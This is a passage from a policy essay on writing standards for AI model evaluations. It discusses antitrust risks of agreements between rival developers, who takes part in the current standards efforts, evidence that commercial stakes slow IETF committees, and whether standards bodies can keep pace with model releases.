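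Paying outsiders to take part would help more than inviting them to comment again. Roberts and Ziosi report calls for small, continuing grants to academics and people from the Global South, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability (2026)* also recommends funding and diversity requirements for committees. A body writing a testing standard could pay ten independent experts for one day a week, for far less than a frontier developer spends on testing. The funder would have some influence over who speaks for the public, so someone other than the developers should choose the experts.

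### What rivals may lawfully agree

In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards vote to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used American electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let stand a jury's antitrust verdict against one of the steel companies.

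The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge a technical standard by weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. They condemn some other agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without that weighing. For AI developers, the risks might run roughly as follows:

| Agreement between rival developers | Antitrust risk | Reason |
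|---|---|---|
| Record the harness and number of attempts in the same way | Low | Customers can compare products more easily |
| Run the same hacking test, then decide separately whether to release | Low | Each developer still competes on quality and timing |
| Release no model that fails the test | Moderate or high | The agreement limits supply, though the safety benefit may be real |
| Release no new flagship model before March | High | Rivals stop competing on speed, whether or not a model is dangerous |
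| Refuse computing power to developers that haven't joined | High | Members could use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors |

Competitors can break antitrust law even when they make an agreement for safety reasons. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. An agreement to delay a dangerous model is easier to justify than that ban, especially if it is based on a published test. But developers would face less legal risk if a regulator ordered the delay, or if each decided for itself after seeing the test result.

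Under a 2004 law, standards organisations that register with the government are not liable for triple damages in antitrust suits over their standards work (Simcoe, 2010, *Standard Setting Committees*). *Antitrust for IETF Participants*, a training page, refers readers to this law and to Circular A-119, a White House policy document, for the definition of a standards organisation. The main requirements are openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The law protects the organisation but not the companies taking part, and it doesn't cover agreements to set prices or divide markets.

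If SAFA didn't meet these requirements, its members could still set a lawful standard, but they would have less protection if somebody sued. They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Simcoe notes that the department has used such letters to let standards groups require members to disclose patent licensing terms in advance.

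The IETF's own guidance, Halpern and Daley's *Antitrust Guidelines for IETF Participants*, explains how to comply with antitrust law and reduce the risks. Open procedure also helps. If Google and OpenAI staff discuss a test on a public list, anyone can check that they discussed scoring and not launch dates, and a smaller developer can object to a proposed rule before it takes effect. Open procedure doesn't protect executives who privately agree on launch dates.

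A company might also persuade a group to adopt a testing technique without disclosing its patent on it, then charge everyone who has to run the test. The IETF requires participants to disclose relevant patents and prefers technology that has no patent claims or that the patent owner licenses for free.

### Who "everybody" would be

Atom's founders wanted everybody to implement their format, and nobody had to join the group to do so. For AI testing, the people most likely to be missing are Chinese developers, developers of open models and small companies. Their part in the current efforts varies a good deal:

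| Effort | Chinese developers | Open-model developers | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appia | None apparent among the founders | Google and OpenAI, which also build closed models; Meta was not a founder | May join, but Appia's FAQ gives no fees |
| SAFA | None reported | Meta and many others not expected in the first evaluations | Membership rules undecided |
| Every Eval Ever | May contribute | EleutherAI is a host, and one of the paper's authors works at Meta | May contribute free |
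| IETF | Huawei and China Mobile staff write drafts | May take part | May take part free |
| ISO/IEC committee | Through China's delegation | Through national delegations | Through national delegations, if they can spare the time |
| International testing network | China is not a member | No membership for companies | No membership for companies |

The IETF's record suggests that Chinese and American companies can write standards together. Huawei supplied more RFC authors than any other organisation in 2018, and Perkins found strong co-authorship between Huawei and Cisco, which compete directly. Weyrauch and Winzen tested whether engineers preferred co-authors from countries with similar political systems and found only weak and inconsistent signs of it, which largely disappeared when they left out Americans. The IETF also held its March 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, with 1,515 people registered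 (Gohil and Mustafa, 2026, *IETF 125 post-meeting survey*). But most of that cooperation concerned how networks connect, and engineers may find it harder to cooperate on a test that could reveal a military use.

A standard that only the leading American developers followed would still be useful, mainly because it would give others time to prepare. These developers build the most capable models, so their models are likely to be the first to reach a new dangerous ability. If their tests found it in January and an open model reached the same level in July, hospitals and software companies would have six months to fix their weaknesses. After that, a criminal could use the open model, and the American developers' safeguards would matter much less.

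Developers that stay out of the body can't entirely avoid its tests, though. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open model and run a published test on it, whether or not its developer helped write the method. An outside tester couldn't learn how the developer trained the model or what its staff had found privately, and the developer could complain that the harness didn't suit its model. If the developer had taken part, it could have raised that complaint before the method was final. Small companies also need a version of the test they can afford. A rule requiring 100 million tokens per attempt might ruin a start-up even if Google could easily pay for it.

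### How company interests slow a committee

Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that newcomers to AI standards committees had slowed the work by reopening questions that were almost settled. Simcoe's study of the IETF suggests that commercial conflict also causes delay.

Simcoe collected the 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once. As a rough measure of how much companies had at stake in each group, he calculated the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

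A simple comparison would be misleading, because groups with many company members might also work on harder technology. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control. These documents go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same groups, but nobody has to comply with them, so companies have less reason to fight over them.

In an invented example, one group's ratio is 60% and another's is 80%. The second group takes 50 days longer over informational documents and 206 days longer over standards. The 156-day difference between those delays is the estimated effect of commercial conflict, and it matches Simcoe's estimate of 7.8 days for each percentage point. Company participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which would have added nearly eight months to a typical standard, when the average standard took 774 days.

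One weakness of the method is that authors could move a contested draft to the informational track to escape a fight. Simcoe tried to correct for this by counting words such as MUST in the first version, which indicate that the author originally wanted a standard. The result is still an estimate from historical data, and AI evaluation is a different subject. But it fits the view that the stakes matter more than the number of pages. Developers have far more reason to fight for months over a harness on which their own model scores best than over the name of the message-limit field.

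A body could reduce that kind of delay by letting someone without a stake in the outcome settle disputes. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the others to give up. In their model, letting a neutral player break deadlocks can work better than waiting or choosing at random, even if that player doesn't know which proposal is best. A government measurement institute with no model to sell might play this role in AI.

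### Standards and models on the same calendar

The IETF has become slower since Simcoe's data ended. The median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020, according to *Characterising the IETF*. Authors revised documents more often, though the documents didn't get longer. Documents in Huitema's sample took an average of three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group. Faster editing and approval at the end would therefore save little time. Survey respondents have rated the timeliness of RFCs "Poor" for five years in a row, though most don't consider the IETF slower than other standards bodies.

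ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi, and Europe's AI standards have missed their deadlines. By comparison, the seven models that UK AISI tested on its cyber ranges were released over 18 months, or one every three months on average.

| Document | Measured from | Time to publication | New models in that time, at one every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom feed format | First working-group draft | 17 months | About 6 |
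| Median RFC of 2020 | First draft | 38 months | About 13 |
| ISO standard | Start of development | 18, 24 or 36 months | 6 to 12 |
| International network's evaluation guide | Meeting on shared principles, December 2025 | 7 months | About 2 |

The rows have different starting points, so small differences between them mean little. Atom also looks slower if the count begins with Ruby's first post, thirty months before publication. The network produced its guide much faster, but the guide is voluntary, and the network's members had already done much of the work.

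Models can change a lot from one to the next. At METR's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months, the length of software task that models can complete would double about nine times in the time the IETF takes to produce a typical RFC, an increase of more than 500-fold.

### A stable core with extensions

Defenders of standards can reply that not everything in a standard has to change with the models. Atom's core has stayed the same since 2005, and Apple was able to add podcast extensions to RSS 2.0 even though its specification was frozen.

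A reporting format could work the same way. Testers will always need to report the model, harness, scoring method and number of attempts. When developers started letting users choose how much reasoning a model does, a tester could have added a field for that setting the same day, without waiting for a committee. If most testers adopted the field, the group could later move it into the core.

With extensions, two testers may record the same thing under different names. Extensions can also shift control away from the committee. Apple gained this kind of influence over podcast feeds without having any authority over RSS. If a large cloud company accepted only reports that included its own added fields, those fields would become compulsory in practice.

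Leaving safety for later is also risky. *From TCP/IP to MCP* recounts how the web's designers first published HTTP without encryption. The IETF had a standard for encrypted connections by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't use them by default. Adoption became widespread only after free certificates, browser warnings and a US government requirement for federal sites. Fields that could embarrass developers, such as one showing whether they withheld failed runs, should therefore be in the core from the start, because the developers with something to hide would have the least reason to add an optional extension.

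The reply works less well for test methods and required tests, which have to change as models improve. Roberts and Ziosi would have formal bodies write lasting rules about process and faster groups, such as AI institutes and MLCommons, write the detailed specifications. For example, a standard might permanently require developers to test for dangerous hacking skills, while a smaller group revised a separate annex of current tests every quarter. That group would then make most of the decisions that developers cared about. If the rules on public drafts, conflicts of interest and appeals applied only to the slow committee, a company that wanted a weaker test could ignore the committee and concentrate on the annex.
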